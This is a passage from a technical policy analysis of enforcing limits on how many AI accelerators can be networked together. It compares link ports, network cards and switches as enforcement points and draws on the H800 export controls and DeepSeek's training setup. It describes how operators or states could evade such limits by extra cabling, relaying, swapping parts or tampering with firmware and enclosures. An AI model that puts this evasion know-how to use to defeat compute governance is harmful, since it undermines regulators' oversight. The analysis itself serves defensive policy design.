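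| Scale-up switches | Scale-up traffic that passes through a switch | 100 GB/s through the NIC | Link ports cabled directly to another rack, up to 900 GB/s |
| Scale-out leaf switches | All traffic that enters a leaf switch, from any card | None | NICs cabled to each other, 100 GB/s; scale-up links to another rack, up to 900 GB/s |

New cabling is a serious risk because the operator would need very little of it. If an accelerator's 900 GB/s is spread over 18 links, each carries 50 GB/s, so three of the rack's 1,296 links would carry 150 GB/s, more than ordinary training needs in the Llama example. The operator would have to run the links beyond their normal range and get the equipment at both ends to accept the connection, but only for a few cables.

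To enforce a limit of 72, the regulator therefore needs a rule in the NICs or leaf switches and a way to keep the scale-up network inside the rack. Link ports that authenticate their partners could keep it there, or inspectors could check the cables.

The regulator would have to enforce a smaller limit on both the scale-up and scale-out networks. If pods contained 36 accelerators, for example, each rack would hold two pods connected by 900 GB/s links. A rule in the NICs or leaf switches would not block traffic over those links, and a rule in the link ports or scale-up switches would not block traffic through the NICs. Even with a limit of 72, an operator whose servers held eight GPUs each would have to build its pods across the scale-out network, and the NICs or leaf switches would have to separate approved traffic from the rest.

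Other clusters have no packet switches on some of their fastest routes. Accelerators can connect by direct cable or through optical circuit switches, which do not read packets, so they cannot check which device sent them. On these routes, the devices at the ends have to enforce any rule about which individual peers may connect.

### What information each device has

A device on a traffic route can enforce the rule only if it can detect whether the traffic breaks it. NICs and switches, as noted earlier, have information only about the devices attached to them, and O'Gara and colleagues add that a server's CPU may also lack information about the wider cluster. None of these devices has a count of the accelerators working together.

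A NIC could try to count its peers from the addresses on the packets it handles. This would miss many of them, because accelerators often relay data for one another. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a common pattern, in which data for another server takes two steps:

1. The sending GPU uses InfiniBand to reach the GPU in the same position in the other server.
2. That GPU passes the data over NVLink to the GPU that needs it.

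DeepSeek spread parts of its model across groups of 64 GPUs in eight servers. Each GPU's network card exchanges that traffic with only seven others, one in each of the other servers, but the data can reach all 63 other GPUs because the receiving GPUs relay it within their servers. If network cards enforced a limit of eight accelerators by counting addresses, they would still let all 64 GPUs work together.

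Averaging gradients in a ring hides even more about which accelerators contributed, because each packet identifies only the last sender. By the time a running total reaches the next rack, it may include work from hundreds of accelerators.

To count distant peers, the system would have to carry their identities from end to end. Every partial total would need a list of the accelerators that had contributed to it, with each accelerator adding its own identity. At 32 bytes per identity, a list of 1,152 accelerators would take up only about 37 kilobytes, compared with 810 GB for the gradient.

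The list is hard to make trustworthy because software on an accelerator could copy the total into a new message and list only itself. To prevent this, trusted hardware would have to track which incoming data went into each result. Petrie and Aarne point out that an accelerator viewed on its own may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication, so a verifier needs to know how data moves between accelerators. Encrypted connections could authenticate a description of the computation that travels with the data. They also suggest comparing logs of what different accelerators held in memory.

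A fixed set avoids the counting problem because each device only has to authenticate its immediate partner and compare lists. As long as every exit enforces the same list, data can't be relayed outside the pod.

### Export chips with slower links

US export controls provide a real case in which a government restricted one route and left another open. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to send a chip to China if the chip met two conditions at once:

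- It could exchange at least 600 GB/s with other chips, counting both directions and all its connections except those to ordinary working memory.
- Its processing score was at least 4,800. The score was the number of trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

The H100 easily met both conditions. Petrie and Aarne give its speed as 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 15,840. NVLink alone provided 900 GB/s of bandwidth.

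A chip was restricted only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could slow the links and keep nearly all the computing power. It modified the A100, the H100's predecessor, in this way to make the A800, and later the H100 to make the H800. According to Zhao and colleagues, the H800 has 400 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth. It also has less computing power for 64-bit arithmetic, a high-precision format that AI training rarely uses. If its PCIe connection matches the H100's 128 GB/s, its total bandwidth is 528 GB/s, just under the threshold.

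The threshold applied to the chip's own connections. A buyer could still give each H800 a fast network card and connect thousands of them.

In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed interconnect bandwidth from the criteria, so slower links no longer exempted a powerful chip. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that the new rule also added a test of "performance density", to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. BIS used the same document to ask for ideas about sets of up to 256 accelerators.

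### How DeepSeek worked with the H800

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800 GPUs, in 256 servers of eight. The model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token, because many of its layers are divided into smaller networks called "experts". In each of these layers, one expert handles every token, and the model picks eight more from 256 others for each token. The experts are on different GPUs, so a lot of data has to move between the GPUs.

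The slower links changed the balance between the two networks. An H100's NVLink is nine times as fast as a 400 Gb/s network card. For the H800, Zhao and colleagues give 200 GB/s over NVLink, of which about 160 GB/s is achievable, and a ratio of roughly four to one. They describe several ways in which they adapted:

- **Network cards.** They gave each server eight 400 Gb/s InfiniBand cards to compensate for the slower links.
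- **Splitting the model.** They avoided tensor parallelism during training. This method splits the arithmetic within each layer across several GPUs and relies heavily on fast links.
- **Choosing experts.** They restricted each token to experts in at most four servers. A token crosses InfiniBand once for each server, and NVLink then distributes it to the right GPUs. If the eight experts were in eight different servers, the token would have to cross eight times.
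- **Smaller numbers.** They sent tokens to the experts in an 8-bit format, which halved that part of the traffic compared with 16 bits.

DeepSeek also used a scheduling method called DualPipe to run communication and computation at the same time, so that the GPUs rarely had to wait for data. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says that communication between servers would otherwise have taken about as long as the computation. However, managing the traffic occupied up to 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800. To measure the overall effect of the slower links, DeepSeek would have had to repeat the run on H100s.

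The H800 restriction capped speed, and any H800 could exchange data with any other, so the case provides no evidence about whether hardware can reliably reject an unapproved chip. The speed cap also did not determine the size of the cluster. Zhao and colleagues say their network design could support 16,384 GPUs, but they deployed just over 2,000 because of policy and regulatory constraints.

The case does show how a capable developer can use a route that regulators leave open. DeepSeek redesigned its software, and even the way its model chose experts, to make the most of its network cards. Developers would probably respond similarly to a peer limit enforced only in the link ports, which would leave the network cards at full speed.

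The limit in BIS's 2023 example would have been much harder to work around. DeepSeek's 2,048 GPUs would have formed eight sets of 256, each connected to the others at only 1 GB/s. In the actual cluster, the network cards for 256 GPUs had a combined speed of 12,800 GB/s. At two bytes per weight, a gradient for the whole model is about 1.34 terabytes. Sending it out of one set would take about a tenth of a second at the actual speed, but 22 minutes at 1 GB/s. DeepSeek would have had to rely on training methods that need far less communication.

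Future hardware may separate the two routes less clearly. Zhao and colleagues want chipmakers to bring the scale-up and scale-out networks together, and suggest putting the NIC in the same package as the accelerator. A single check in that package could then cover both routes. They also propose network adapters that can forward a packet from the scale-out network to a particular GPU on the scale-up network. Checking only the first device to receive a packet would then not be enough, because the adapter could pass it on to any accelerator in the rack.

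## How well each placement resists tampering

A rule on the right route still fails if the operator can alter the device that enforces it. How strong the protection has to be depends on the operator's resources and on whether it minds getting caught.

### Who might tamper

Petrie and Aarne want security good enough that circumvention isn't worthwhile for most operators in most circumstances, but they don't ask for it to be perfect. Their threat models include a company or a state that must avoid detection, and a state that breaks the rule openly.

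A company can involve only a few trusted employees in tampering, because any of them might report it. If inspectors check equipment at random, the company can physically alter only a few devices, perhaps ones it could plausibly report as lost. Petrie and Aarne also expect it to look for firmware flaws it could explain away if somebody noticed them. Larger conspiracies do happen. Petrie and Aarne point out that dozens of employees took part in Volkswagen's emissions fraud.

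Switches rank well against such a company because inspectors can check every one of them. NICs rank slightly lower. The accelerator's link ports are at least as hard to alter, but their extra resistance may be unnecessary. These rankings assume that an administrator cannot change the rule with an ordinary command.

A state that cheats in secret could assign hundreds of specialists to tampering. It might also take part in designing or manufacturing the hardware, and plant a weakness subtle enough to survive a review. If the state makes its own accelerators, link ports become the worst placement, because outsiders can't fully check such a complex chip. A small device in a network card or switch, with a design that both sides have examined, is then the better choice. If the state must buy its accelerators from the country that is checking it, link ports keep their advantage.

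A state that breaks the rule openly no longer needs secrecy, so it can expel the inspectors and put thousands of experts to work on defeating the limits. Switches resist tampering least in this case, because the state can replace them or run cables around them. Unprotected network cards are only slightly better. Link ports resist tampering best, because the state cannot remove them without losing the accelerators it wants to use.

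### Signed firmware and on-die logic

Nvidia's accelerators, network cards and rack switches all have protected firmware. In theory, secure boot and rollback protection can make the three placements equally hard to reprogram.

Signed firmware does not stop an operator from changing a setting that the genuine firmware allows. An administrator can turn off a GPU's confidential mode, take a BlueField card out of Zero Trust mode or merge two switch partitions without invalidating any signature. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that hardware often lets its owner disable secure boot. An update could probably remove that option, but manufacturers' earlier attempts left flaws that attackers could exploit.

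Software outside the firmware is weaker still, because the operator can easily modify or replace it. A driver that blocked links between consumer GPUs would do little to restrain an owner who controlled the server. Hardware differences between consumer and data-centre products have not reliably kept consumer cards out of data centres either. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for AI work in data centres. As one defence, they suggest that components compare identifiers and stop working in unfamiliar combinations. The same check could tie a network card to a particular accelerator.

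Logic on the accelerator's die is physically harder to reach than a cable or a circuit board. The features on a chip are also getting smaller and harder to find, which hinders attackers but also makes it harder for a defender to find a planted weakness. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the laboratory equipment for altering these features is getting cheaper.

Enforcing the limit on the die also has a commercial disadvantage. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that security experts wanted part of the chip reserved for security functions, which Nvidia's GPUs lack. One expert said it was very difficult to persuade hardware companies to give up performance for security. A NIC or switch also has to be fast, but a small separate processor that only applies the rule does not.

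A manufacturer can issue a fix for a firmware flaw, but an operator that benefits from the flaw has no reason to install the fix. Petrie and Aarne suggest that expiring licences could specify the oldest firmware version allowed. With a three-month licence, the operator could keep using the flaw for up to three months. A shorter licence would reduce that time but create more work for honest operators.

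### Seals and enclosures

Tamper-evident protection is the easiest kind to add. Petrie and Aarne suggest borrowing seals and round-the-clock cameras from the monitoring of nuclear materials, and most data centres already have cameras. They acknowledge that specialists could apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but think it would be hard to do this to a large share of a data centre's accelerators unnoticed.

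That reassurance is weaker for a peer limit than for most rules. An operator has to defeat an expiring licence on every accelerator it uses, but it can join pods by compromising only one or two devices in each, as in O'Gara and colleagues' bridge attack. A seal that works on 98% of devices might therefore not be enough to keep pods separate.

A tamper-responsive enclosure offers more protection. It has sensors in its walls and a battery that keeps them working when the power is off, including during shipment. Another kind of enclosure derives a secret key from tiny variations in its walls, so breaking in destroys the key. It needs no battery, but reading the key can take seconds, so Petrie and Aarne would add active sensors to catch a fast attack.

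Level 4 is the highest rating for cryptographic devices under the US government's FIPS 140 standard. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with that rating, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne nevertheless think that states could probably defeat the best current enclosures, and they say the cost per device is difficult to estimate.

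The tamper response also has to destroy something the operator needs. If a switch or network card erased its keys, the accelerators would still work with a replacement. An enclosure around either device therefore does little against an operator who openly defies the limits, unless the accelerator is built not to work without that device or shares its enclosure. When the rule is enforced on the accelerator die, the enforcing circuit is already part of the chip the operator wants.

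### Cooling and repairs

As far as the published literature indicates, nobody sells an enclosure of this kind for a modern accelerator, and heat is one likely reason. O'Gara and colleagues note that much of the research on tamper protection concerns smart cards and microcontrollers, which use little power. An Nvidia B200, a Blackwell GPU, gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the 72 accelerators in one rack of the example cluster would produce up to about 86 kilowatts.

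A barrier between the chip and its cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. A larger enclosure can hold both the chip and the cooler, but air or liquid then has to pass through its walls, and an attacker might get in through any opening. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the openings with metal foam, which leaves no straight path inside. For liquid cooling, the enclosure could contain a closed loop that passes its heat to a second loop at the wall. A network card gives off much less heat and would be easier to enclose, but the accelerator would then be outside the enclosure.

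Repairs are at least as awkward. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B, which used about 16,000 H100s and was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems. At the same rate per chip, the example cluster would be interrupted every day or two, though not every interruption would require someone to open the equipment.

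A technician who can open an enclosure can also tamper with it, so Petrie and Aarne would prefer never to open one after sealing it. This favours small enclosures, which are less likely to contain a failed accelerator. If 3% of accelerators fail each year, the illustrative rate used earlier, a sealed tray of four has an 11% chance of at least one failure in a year, and a sealed rack of 72 has an 89% chance. But a rack-sized enclosure needs less redesign and leaves more room for cooling.

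One solution is to seal spare accelerators inside. Petrie and Aarne think this would work better in a rack like Nvidia's, where every accelerator connects through central switches, than in Google's TPU grids, where data may have to be routed around a dead chip. The spares cost money, and the rule has to allow for them. If a pod of 72 has four additional spares, the operator gets 76 working accelerators for a while unless something keeps the spares switched off.

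False alarms would also be expensive. If each accelerator in the example cluster had its own enclosure, and each enclosure triggered by mistake once in ten years, the cluster would have about 115 false alarms a year, or one every three days. An operator could probably tolerate this if each false alarm only erased keys that the manufacturer could restore, but would be much less willing to accept it if each one destroyed an accelerator.

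### Thousands of checks on one die

The strongest on-chip option described in public would spread the protection across the whole accelerator. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, on the die. Each would independently control a minor but essential function, such as addition or routing data within the chip. This is a design on paper, with no manufactured chip or test results.

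Each block would work as follows:

1. The block generates a random number and sends it to an outside authority, probably through the chip's owner.
2. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature using a public key built into its circuitry, then increases its usage allowance.
4. The allowance falls by one with each operation. When it reaches zero, the block stops the function it controls.

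The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on, so an owner cannot keep a chip running by cutting it off from the authority. Each block generates its own number, so a licence for one block does not work on another and cannot be reused.

The attacker would have to defeat most or all of the blocks without damaging the functions they control, whereas usually an attacker has to find only one weakness. Suppose the attacker had a 99.9% chance of succeeding with each block, and the chip had 10,000 blocks. The chance of defeating them all would be 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000. A block takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

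This calculation, like the earlier one for layered checks, works only if the blocks fail independently. Petrie therefore proposes mixing designs, including some that use different cryptography and some that use none. To limit the damage from a stolen signing key, he suggests requiring several parties to sign and using different keys for different batches of chips.

Petrie's main concern is a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion to unlock at least 10,000 chips. He treats resistance to a state that attacks the chips openly as a more ambitious goal. A peer limit can fail after far fewer chips are compromised, so a design that prevents the secret project from unlocking 10,000 chips may still not protect the limit.

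Petrie's proposal is for an off-switch and would need further work to enforce a peer limit. Designers could place many blocks along the path to the link ports and the PCIe port, so that no single circuit decided whether data could leave. In Petrie's main design, the chip also stores only a public key, so it has no secret to steal. A peer limit would lose that advantage, because each accelerator would need a private key to prove its identity. Anyone who extracted that key could make an unapproved device pass as an approved one, however many blocks the original chip contained.

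### How many devices an operator has to defeat

The example cluster has 1,152 accelerators, 1,152 NICs, 144 scale-up switch trays and 68 scale-out switches. Switches are easier both to guard and to defeat because there are fewer of them, but these two effects are less evenly balanced than they seem.

Suppose the limit is 72, so each rack is a pod, and the operator wants to join all 16 racks. If the NICs enforce the rule, the operator needs to compromise one card per rack for training adapted to slow links, or two 100 GB/s cards per rack for ordinary training in the Llama example. If the accelerators enforce it instead, the numbers are the same, assuming the die controls traffic on both routes.

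Among the scale-out switches, only the 36 leaf switches need the rule. Some leaf switches serve parts of two racks, so the operator could reach all 16 racks by compromising eight carefully chosen ones. Each rack would then have at least eight unrestricted ports, with a combined speed of 800 GB/s.

| Where the rule is | Devices to guard | Fewest to defeat, training adapted to slow links | Fewest to defeat, ordinary training |
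|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 1,152 | 16 | 32 |
| NICs | 1,152 | 16 | 32 |
| Leaf switches | 36 | 8 | 8 |

The operator therefore has to defeat two to four times as many NICs as leaf switches. The difference is larger for inspectors. If they open devices at random and can recognise an altered one, they would have to open about 100 NICs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that the operator had altered if it had altered 32, or nearly 200 if it had altered 16. For the same chance with leaf switches, they would need to open only ten, and they could fairly easily open all 36.

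Having fewer devices favours the defender when the operator has to hide. Once the operator stops hiding, inspections end and security depends on how hard each device is to defeat. A state could easily defeat eight switches or 32 network cards. It might also be able to defeat 32 accelerators, though each would probably take much longer.

The scale-up trays matter when pods are smaller than a rack. If pods have 36 accelerators and only those trays enforce the rule, defeating it in one of a rack's nine trays would reconnect the rack's two halves. Each accelerator sends a ninth of its 900 GB/s through each tray, so the halves could exchange 3,600 GB/s in each direction. Defeating the rule in 16 of the 144 trays, one in each rack, would be enough to do this in every rack.

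These counts can also make a network look safer than it is. If the devices accept any instruction from their control software, the operator has to defeat only 16 rack controllers or, on an InfiniBand scale-out network, a single subnet manager. Having many devices makes tampering harder only if each one checks the regulator's signature itself.

### Flaws that work on every device

An attack that someone has to repeat by hand takes more work with every device. A flaw in shared firmware may be hard to find, but using it again takes almost no effort. A stolen signing key can be just as damaging. Petrie and Aarne expect a state that openly broke a treaty to look for flaws it could exploit across its whole stock of accelerators.

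*TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that extracted secrets from protected server processors. Both required physical access to each machine, and fully fixing the flaws requires new hardware. *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in well-guarded data centres are safer from such attacks. A customer who trusts the data centre's operator can take reassurance from this, but a regulator cannot, because the operator controls the guards.

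In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* reported that software alone could expose a root secret in Milan, an older generation of AMD server processors. An owner with a working version of such an attack could presumably repeat it on other Milan processors without opening a server.

These attacks target CPUs, but Nvidia's confidential mode also depends on the CPU. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), the mode inherits the security assumptions of the CPU's protection, and an attacker who compromises the protected virtual machine undermines the GPU's protection too. In the Blackwell servers that Asad and Grunseid tested, the GPU releases its session keys only after checks that include evidence from an Intel CPU. A peer limit built on this system would have the same weakness. Link ports that authenticated each other with their own keys, without relying on the CPU, could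 avoid it.

None of these attacks targeted a network card or a switch, but that is weak evidence that those devices are safer, because researchers have had good reason to concentrate on CPUs, which protect the secrets of cloud customers. Security bulletins for NICs, DPUs and switches don't provide a fair ranking either, because they list only the flaws that somebody found and the manufacturer disclosed. A product that gets more scrutiny may therefore have more bulletins. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. That count is a reason for caution about complex security hardware in general, but it is little help in comparing a card with a die.

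If half the racks used cards from a different manufacturer, a flaw in one product would affect only half the cluster. O'Gara and colleagues add that operators replace accelerators after roughly three years. If each generation corrects its predecessor's flaws, attackers have to find new ones each time, although the old chips keep working after the new ones arrive.

### Missing tests

No one appears to have publicly tested a peer limit against a capable attacker in any of the three placements. There may be little to test yet, because surveys cited in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) found that enforcement mechanisms were mostly policy proposals, without chip designs that anyone could build.

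O'Gara and colleagues say existing tamper protections also haven't been extensively tested on the kind of high-performance chips used for AI. If chip designers won't cooperate, O'Gara and colleagues suggest starting with reconfigurable chips as a substitute. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing tamper-evident methods to data-centre accelerators would take 2 to 10 person-years, and they want outside specialists to try to break the result. Experts interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* said hardware companies rarely invite leading security laboratories to try to break their products.

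The most useful tests would measure how much time and money it takes to defeat the first device, and how much less each later one takes. Without those figures, nobody can say whether a state would need a week or several years to alter 32 accelerators.

The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes limits on the bandwidth between chips, but states that verification would probably also need some combination of tamper-proof cameras, mechanisms on the chips and on-site inspectors. If the treaty's technical body decided that the available methods could not provide enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

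## Which companies must cooperate and how easily parts are replaced

If an operator can buy an unrestricted network card, it can replace a restricted one instead of breaking into it. So at least one company has to build a part that enforces the limit, and the makers of compatible parts have to stop selling versions that don't. When many companies make a part, one of them will probably agree to build the enforcing version, but the regulator then has to control many other sellers. A sole supplier can block the plan by refusing to cooperate, but if it agrees, the operator can't buy an unrestricted version from another company.

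### Who designs each part and signs its firmware

The company that designs a chip normally also signs the chip's firmware. Petrie and Aarne point out that a regulator would therefore probably need substantial help from that company, even for a change that required no new hardware. They add that several manufacturers make components for each accelerator, so the help could sometimes come from a company other than the accelerator's designer.

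| Part | Main designers, who normally sign the firmware | Could the owner of an Nvidia rack buy it elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator, including its link ports | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei | Only by giving up the Nvidia accelerator |
| NIC or DPU | Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD; some cloud companies for their own use | Yes |
| Scale-up switch | Nvidia for NVLink; various companies for other accelerators | Not without Nvidia's cooperation |
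| Scale-out switch | Broadcom, Nvidia, Cisco and Marvell for the chips; many companies for the boxes and software | Yes, if it uses the same protocol |

Nvidia and AMD mostly sell accelerators to other companies, so a regulator can deal with a supplier that doesn't operate the chips. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips run mainly in their designers' own data centres, so the company signing the firmware would also be the one the limit is meant to restrain. Huawei makes both accelerators and network equipment, so its consent might be enough to enforce a limit at the link ports, network cards or switches of an all-Huawei cluster. But a US regulator has little chance of getting that consent without an agreement with China.

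Buyers have a wider choice of network cards. Broadcom and AMD sell cards that compete with Nvidia's, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft have their own cards for their clouds. The choice is widest on Ethernet, because InfiniBand equipment comes almost entirely from Nvidia. Ethernet accounted for more than two-thirds of switch sales in AI clusters in 2025, according to *Ethernet More than Doubles Size of InfiniBand as the Leading Fabric* (2026) by the market research firm Dell'Oro Group. The firm attributes this partly to supply shortages, which have made buyers want several suppliers.

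Celestica, a Canadian electronics manufacturer, and Nvidia together made about half of those Ethernet sales. If Nvidia also made nearly all the InfiniBand sales, the two companies had around two-thirds of the market. Arista and Cisco ranked third and fourth for Ethernet in the first quarter of this year, according to Dell'Oro Group's *Ethernet Extends Lead in AI Scale-Out Networks Despite Strong InfiniBand Rebound* (2026), and Arista would have been close to the leaders if the ranking had included its deferred revenue. An agreement with only Celestica and Nvidia would therefore leave other large suppliers free to sell unrestricted switches, and putting those in eight carefully chosen positions would reconnect all 16 racks of the example cluster.

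A switch can also involve several companies. Upscale AI (2026), a networking company, plans to sell switches that combine Nvidia's chips with its own version of SONiC, an open-source operating system for switches. If the peer limit existed only in the operating system, an operator could remove it by installing a different operating system. To prevent this, either the switch's startup code would have to reject unapproved software or the switch chip would have to enforce the limit.

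Putting the rule in the chip would also involve fewer companies, because far fewer companies design switch chips than sell switches. Broadcom and Nvidia seem to be the most important. *Marvell Aktie* (2026), a stock-market note, reports one analyst's view that Marvell is in a weaker position than either. The regulator would still have to deal with Cisco, which designs its own chips, and with Chinese suppliers such as Huawei and Centec.

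### Shared standards for scale-up links

In an ordinary Nvidia rack, Nvidia designs both the link ports and the scale-up switches, so its consent is enough to put the limits in either one. Three developments could change this by letting more companies build compatible equipment.

NVLink Fusion, which Nvidia launched in May 2025, lets other companies' accelerators communicate with Nvidia GPUs over fast links (TechRadar, *Nvidia pulls Marvell into proprietary interconnect ecosystem*). NVIDIA (2026) announced in March that it had invested $2 billion in Marvell. Marvell will supply custom accelerators and scale-up networking compatible with NVLink Fusion, and Nvidia will supply the NVLink technology, CPUs, NICs, DPUs and Ethernet switches.

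Other chip designers have joined since. ServerNews' *d-Matrix присоединилась к альянсу NVLink Fusion* (2026) reports that d-Matrix, a start-up that designs accelerators, licensed the technology in September. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia pours $3.5 billion into MediaTek* reports that MediaTek will also use it for custom accelerators and that Nvidia is investing $3.5 billion in MediaTek.

Each new NVLink Fusion licensee adds a company that would have to protect a private key inside its accelerator. But the licensees all depend on Nvidia for the link technology, so Nvidia could probably make peer authentication a condition of future licences.

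UALink is an open alternative to NVLink from an industry consortium founded in 2024. The consortium could write peer authentication into the standard, so a regulator would not have to negotiate a separate design with every company. Each accelerator maker would still have to implement it, and a company that disliked the requirement could use another kind of link.

In April the consortium ratified version 2.0, which includes a specification for chiplets, small chips that manufacturers combine into one processor (ServerNews' *Интерконнект UALink дорос до версии 2.0* lists the changes). In principle, a specialist could design one link chiplet that enforced the limit and supply it for several makers' accelerators. Those makers would have to choose to use it, but they would not each have to design the check themselves.

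However, UALink's prospects have worsened. In April there was still no hardware even for version 1.0, and the consortium's chairman expected chips to go on sale in 2027. *UALink adopters drop the technology as Marvell cancels native UALink switches* (Shilov, 2026) reported on 4 December that Marvell had abandoned its dedicated UALink switches. Marvell's chief executive told investors that leading customers had moved towards Ethernet, according to MarketBeat's *What Marvell Technology (MRVL) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*. Marvell has moved its UALink engineers to Ethernet and expects to support customers who run UALink over Ethernet.

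Ethernet is already moving into scale-up networks. DIGITIMES's *全球AI後端乙太網路交換器3Q26銷售額倍增 1.6T出貨破百萬埠* (2026) describes large-scale deployments beginning there after years of dominance by proprietary links. Cooney's *Arista steps up its Ethernet challenge to Nvidia’s AI scale-up networking fabric* (2026) reports that in October Arista announced new designs for Ethernet scale-up and scale-out networks, along with partnerships with AMD, Arm, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft and Qualcomm. NVLink still dominated scale-up networks in July, but Dell'Oro Group's *AI Back-end Switch Sales to Approach $1 Trillion* (2026) forecasts that Ethernet will lead by the end of the decade.

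| Scale-up link | Who would have to put a check in the link ports | Who could sell an unrestricted switch | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink in Nvidia's own racks | Nvidia | Nvidia | The dominant technology |
| NVLink Fusion | Nvidia and each licensed accelerator designer | Nvidia and suppliers it works with, such as Marvell | Several chip designers have signed up |
| UALink | Each accelerator designer that uses it | Any company that builds to the standard | Version 2.0 ratified; chips expected in 2027; Marvell has dropped dedicated switches |
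| Ethernet | Each accelerator designer that uses it | Any maker of a compatible Ethernet switch | Large-scale deployments have begun |

The move to Ethernet would weaken a limit in the scale-up switches most, because operators could buy those switches from many companies. It could also weaken a limit in the NICs, which relies on the scale-up network ending at the edge of the rack. To extend an NVLink network beyond the rack, an operator would need switches that only Nvidia and its partners can supply. With Ethernet, the operator might be able to use equipment from a dozen suppliers, although some scale-up versions of Ethernet may have features that ordinary switches lack.

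### Amazon's network cards in Nvidia racks

Amazon uses its own network cards in NVL72 racks, which is the clearest example of an operator replacing a part that could enforce a peer limit. It keeps Nvidia's GPUs and the NVLink connections between them, and changes only the equipment that connects the GPUs to the scale-out network.

Replacing a network card is practical because its connections are fairly standard, with PCIe on the server side and a protocol the operator chooses on the network side. Amazon also designs its own cards and runs its own network, so it can adapt the two to each other. A smaller company could buy cards from Broadcom or AMD, though it would need suitable drivers and might lose features that work only with Nvidia's cards.

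An operator could use the same freedom to remove a restricted card. Ordinary training in the Llama example needs 131 GB/s out of each of the example cluster's 16 racks. Three unrestricted 50 GB/s cards per rack would be enough, so the operator could connect all the racks by replacing 48 cards, about 4% of the total. It would not have to defeat any security feature, because the new cards could communicate with one another without using the restricted ones. Only another check, such as a rule in the leaf switches or an inspection of the servers, would stop this.

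Replacing restricted parts is much less effective against a limit in the accelerators. An operator that removes a restricted accelerator loses its computing power, and a replacement from another maker could not bridge pods because the remaining accelerators would not exchange data with it at high speed.

Scale-out switches are about as easy to replace as network cards. An operator can replace one maker's Ethernet switch with another's if the new one is fast enough and supports the features the cluster uses. Operators of InfiniBand clusters have less choice. They could change to Ethernet, but they would have to replace or reconfigure the network cards as well as replace the switches.

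The easiest part to replace is probably the server's management module, which controls functions such as startup and power monitoring. In NVL72 racks it follows a design close to an industry standard, and Petrie and Aarne note that operators can usually exchange such modules without changing the main board. But traffic between accelerators doesn't pass through the module, so it could report on a server but not block a connection.

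### Replacing parts that fail

Honest operators also need to replace parts. At the illustrative failure rate of 3% a year used earlier, the example cluster would lose about 35 accelerators annually. If the accelerators could connect only to a fixed set of others, somebody would have to approve every replacement, unless that set already included spares. A cluster a hundred times larger would need nine or ten approvals a day.

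A limit in the network cards would need about the same number of approvals if cards failed as often as accelerators, but the operator could replace a failed accelerator without asking anyone, because the list would identify only the cards. A limit in the switches would cause the least work. At the same failure rate, about one of the 36 leaf switches would fail each year, and its replacement could load the approved settings for the old switch's ports.

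The convenience comes with the same drawback as scale-up partitions based on position, because an inspector would have to check what was plugged into each port.

### Why a scale-up switch is harder to replace

A substitute for one of Nvidia's scale-up switches would have to use the NVLink protocol, fit the rack's cabling and work with Nvidia's control software. For training, it might also have to add up gradients as they pass through it. A competitor could not easily build such a switch without information from Nvidia.

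The same difficulty exists outside Nvidia's systems. Astera Labs (2026), which makes connectivity chips, says the largest cloud companies use their own scale-up protocols and network layouts. It works with them to adapt its switches to each platform. A company that wanted to sell a scale-up switch with a built-in peer limit would need similar help from the cloud companies, so a regulator could not easily turn to an outside supplier, as it might for a network card. The operator would also have trouble replacing a restricted switch with an unrestricted one.

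PCIe offers a partial alternative. In June, Astera Labs demonstrated a switch that can connect up to 80 accelerators from any manufacturer over PCIe, according to Tom's Hardware's *Astera Labs showcases 320-lane PCIe 6.0 switch* (2026). The switch has a total bandwidth of 20 terabits a second, or about 31 GB/s for each of the 80 accelerators. A Blackwell GPU's NVLink connection is about 29 times as fast. The company had not yet demonstrated a cluster of 80 and was still supplying samples to large cloud companies. Production was due to increase in the second half of the year.

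The slower connection would still be useful for joining pods. In the Llama example, five accelerators in each pod, at 31 GB/s each, could together carry the traffic that ordinary training needs. If an operator could extend PCIe connections between racks, that traffic would pass through neither a NIC nor an NVLink switch. A regulator that relied on those parts would therefore need either inspectors who looked for PCIe switches or accelerators that checked what was connected to their PCIe ports.

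### An accelerator that rejects unapproved parts

The accelerator could also prevent substitution by working only with NICs and switches that have an approved identity. At startup, it would test the card with the same kind of challenge that link ports could use on each other. If the card failed, the accelerator would block it from directly reading the accelerator's memory.

This would only partly stop Amazon's kind of substitution, because an unapproved card could still receive data through the CPU. Requiring an approved card at startup would not solve the problem either, because the operator could leave that card in place to pass the test and send the data through another card in the same server. To prevent that, the accelerator would have to encrypt its output so that only an approved card could decrypt it, and the approved card would have to control what it passed on.

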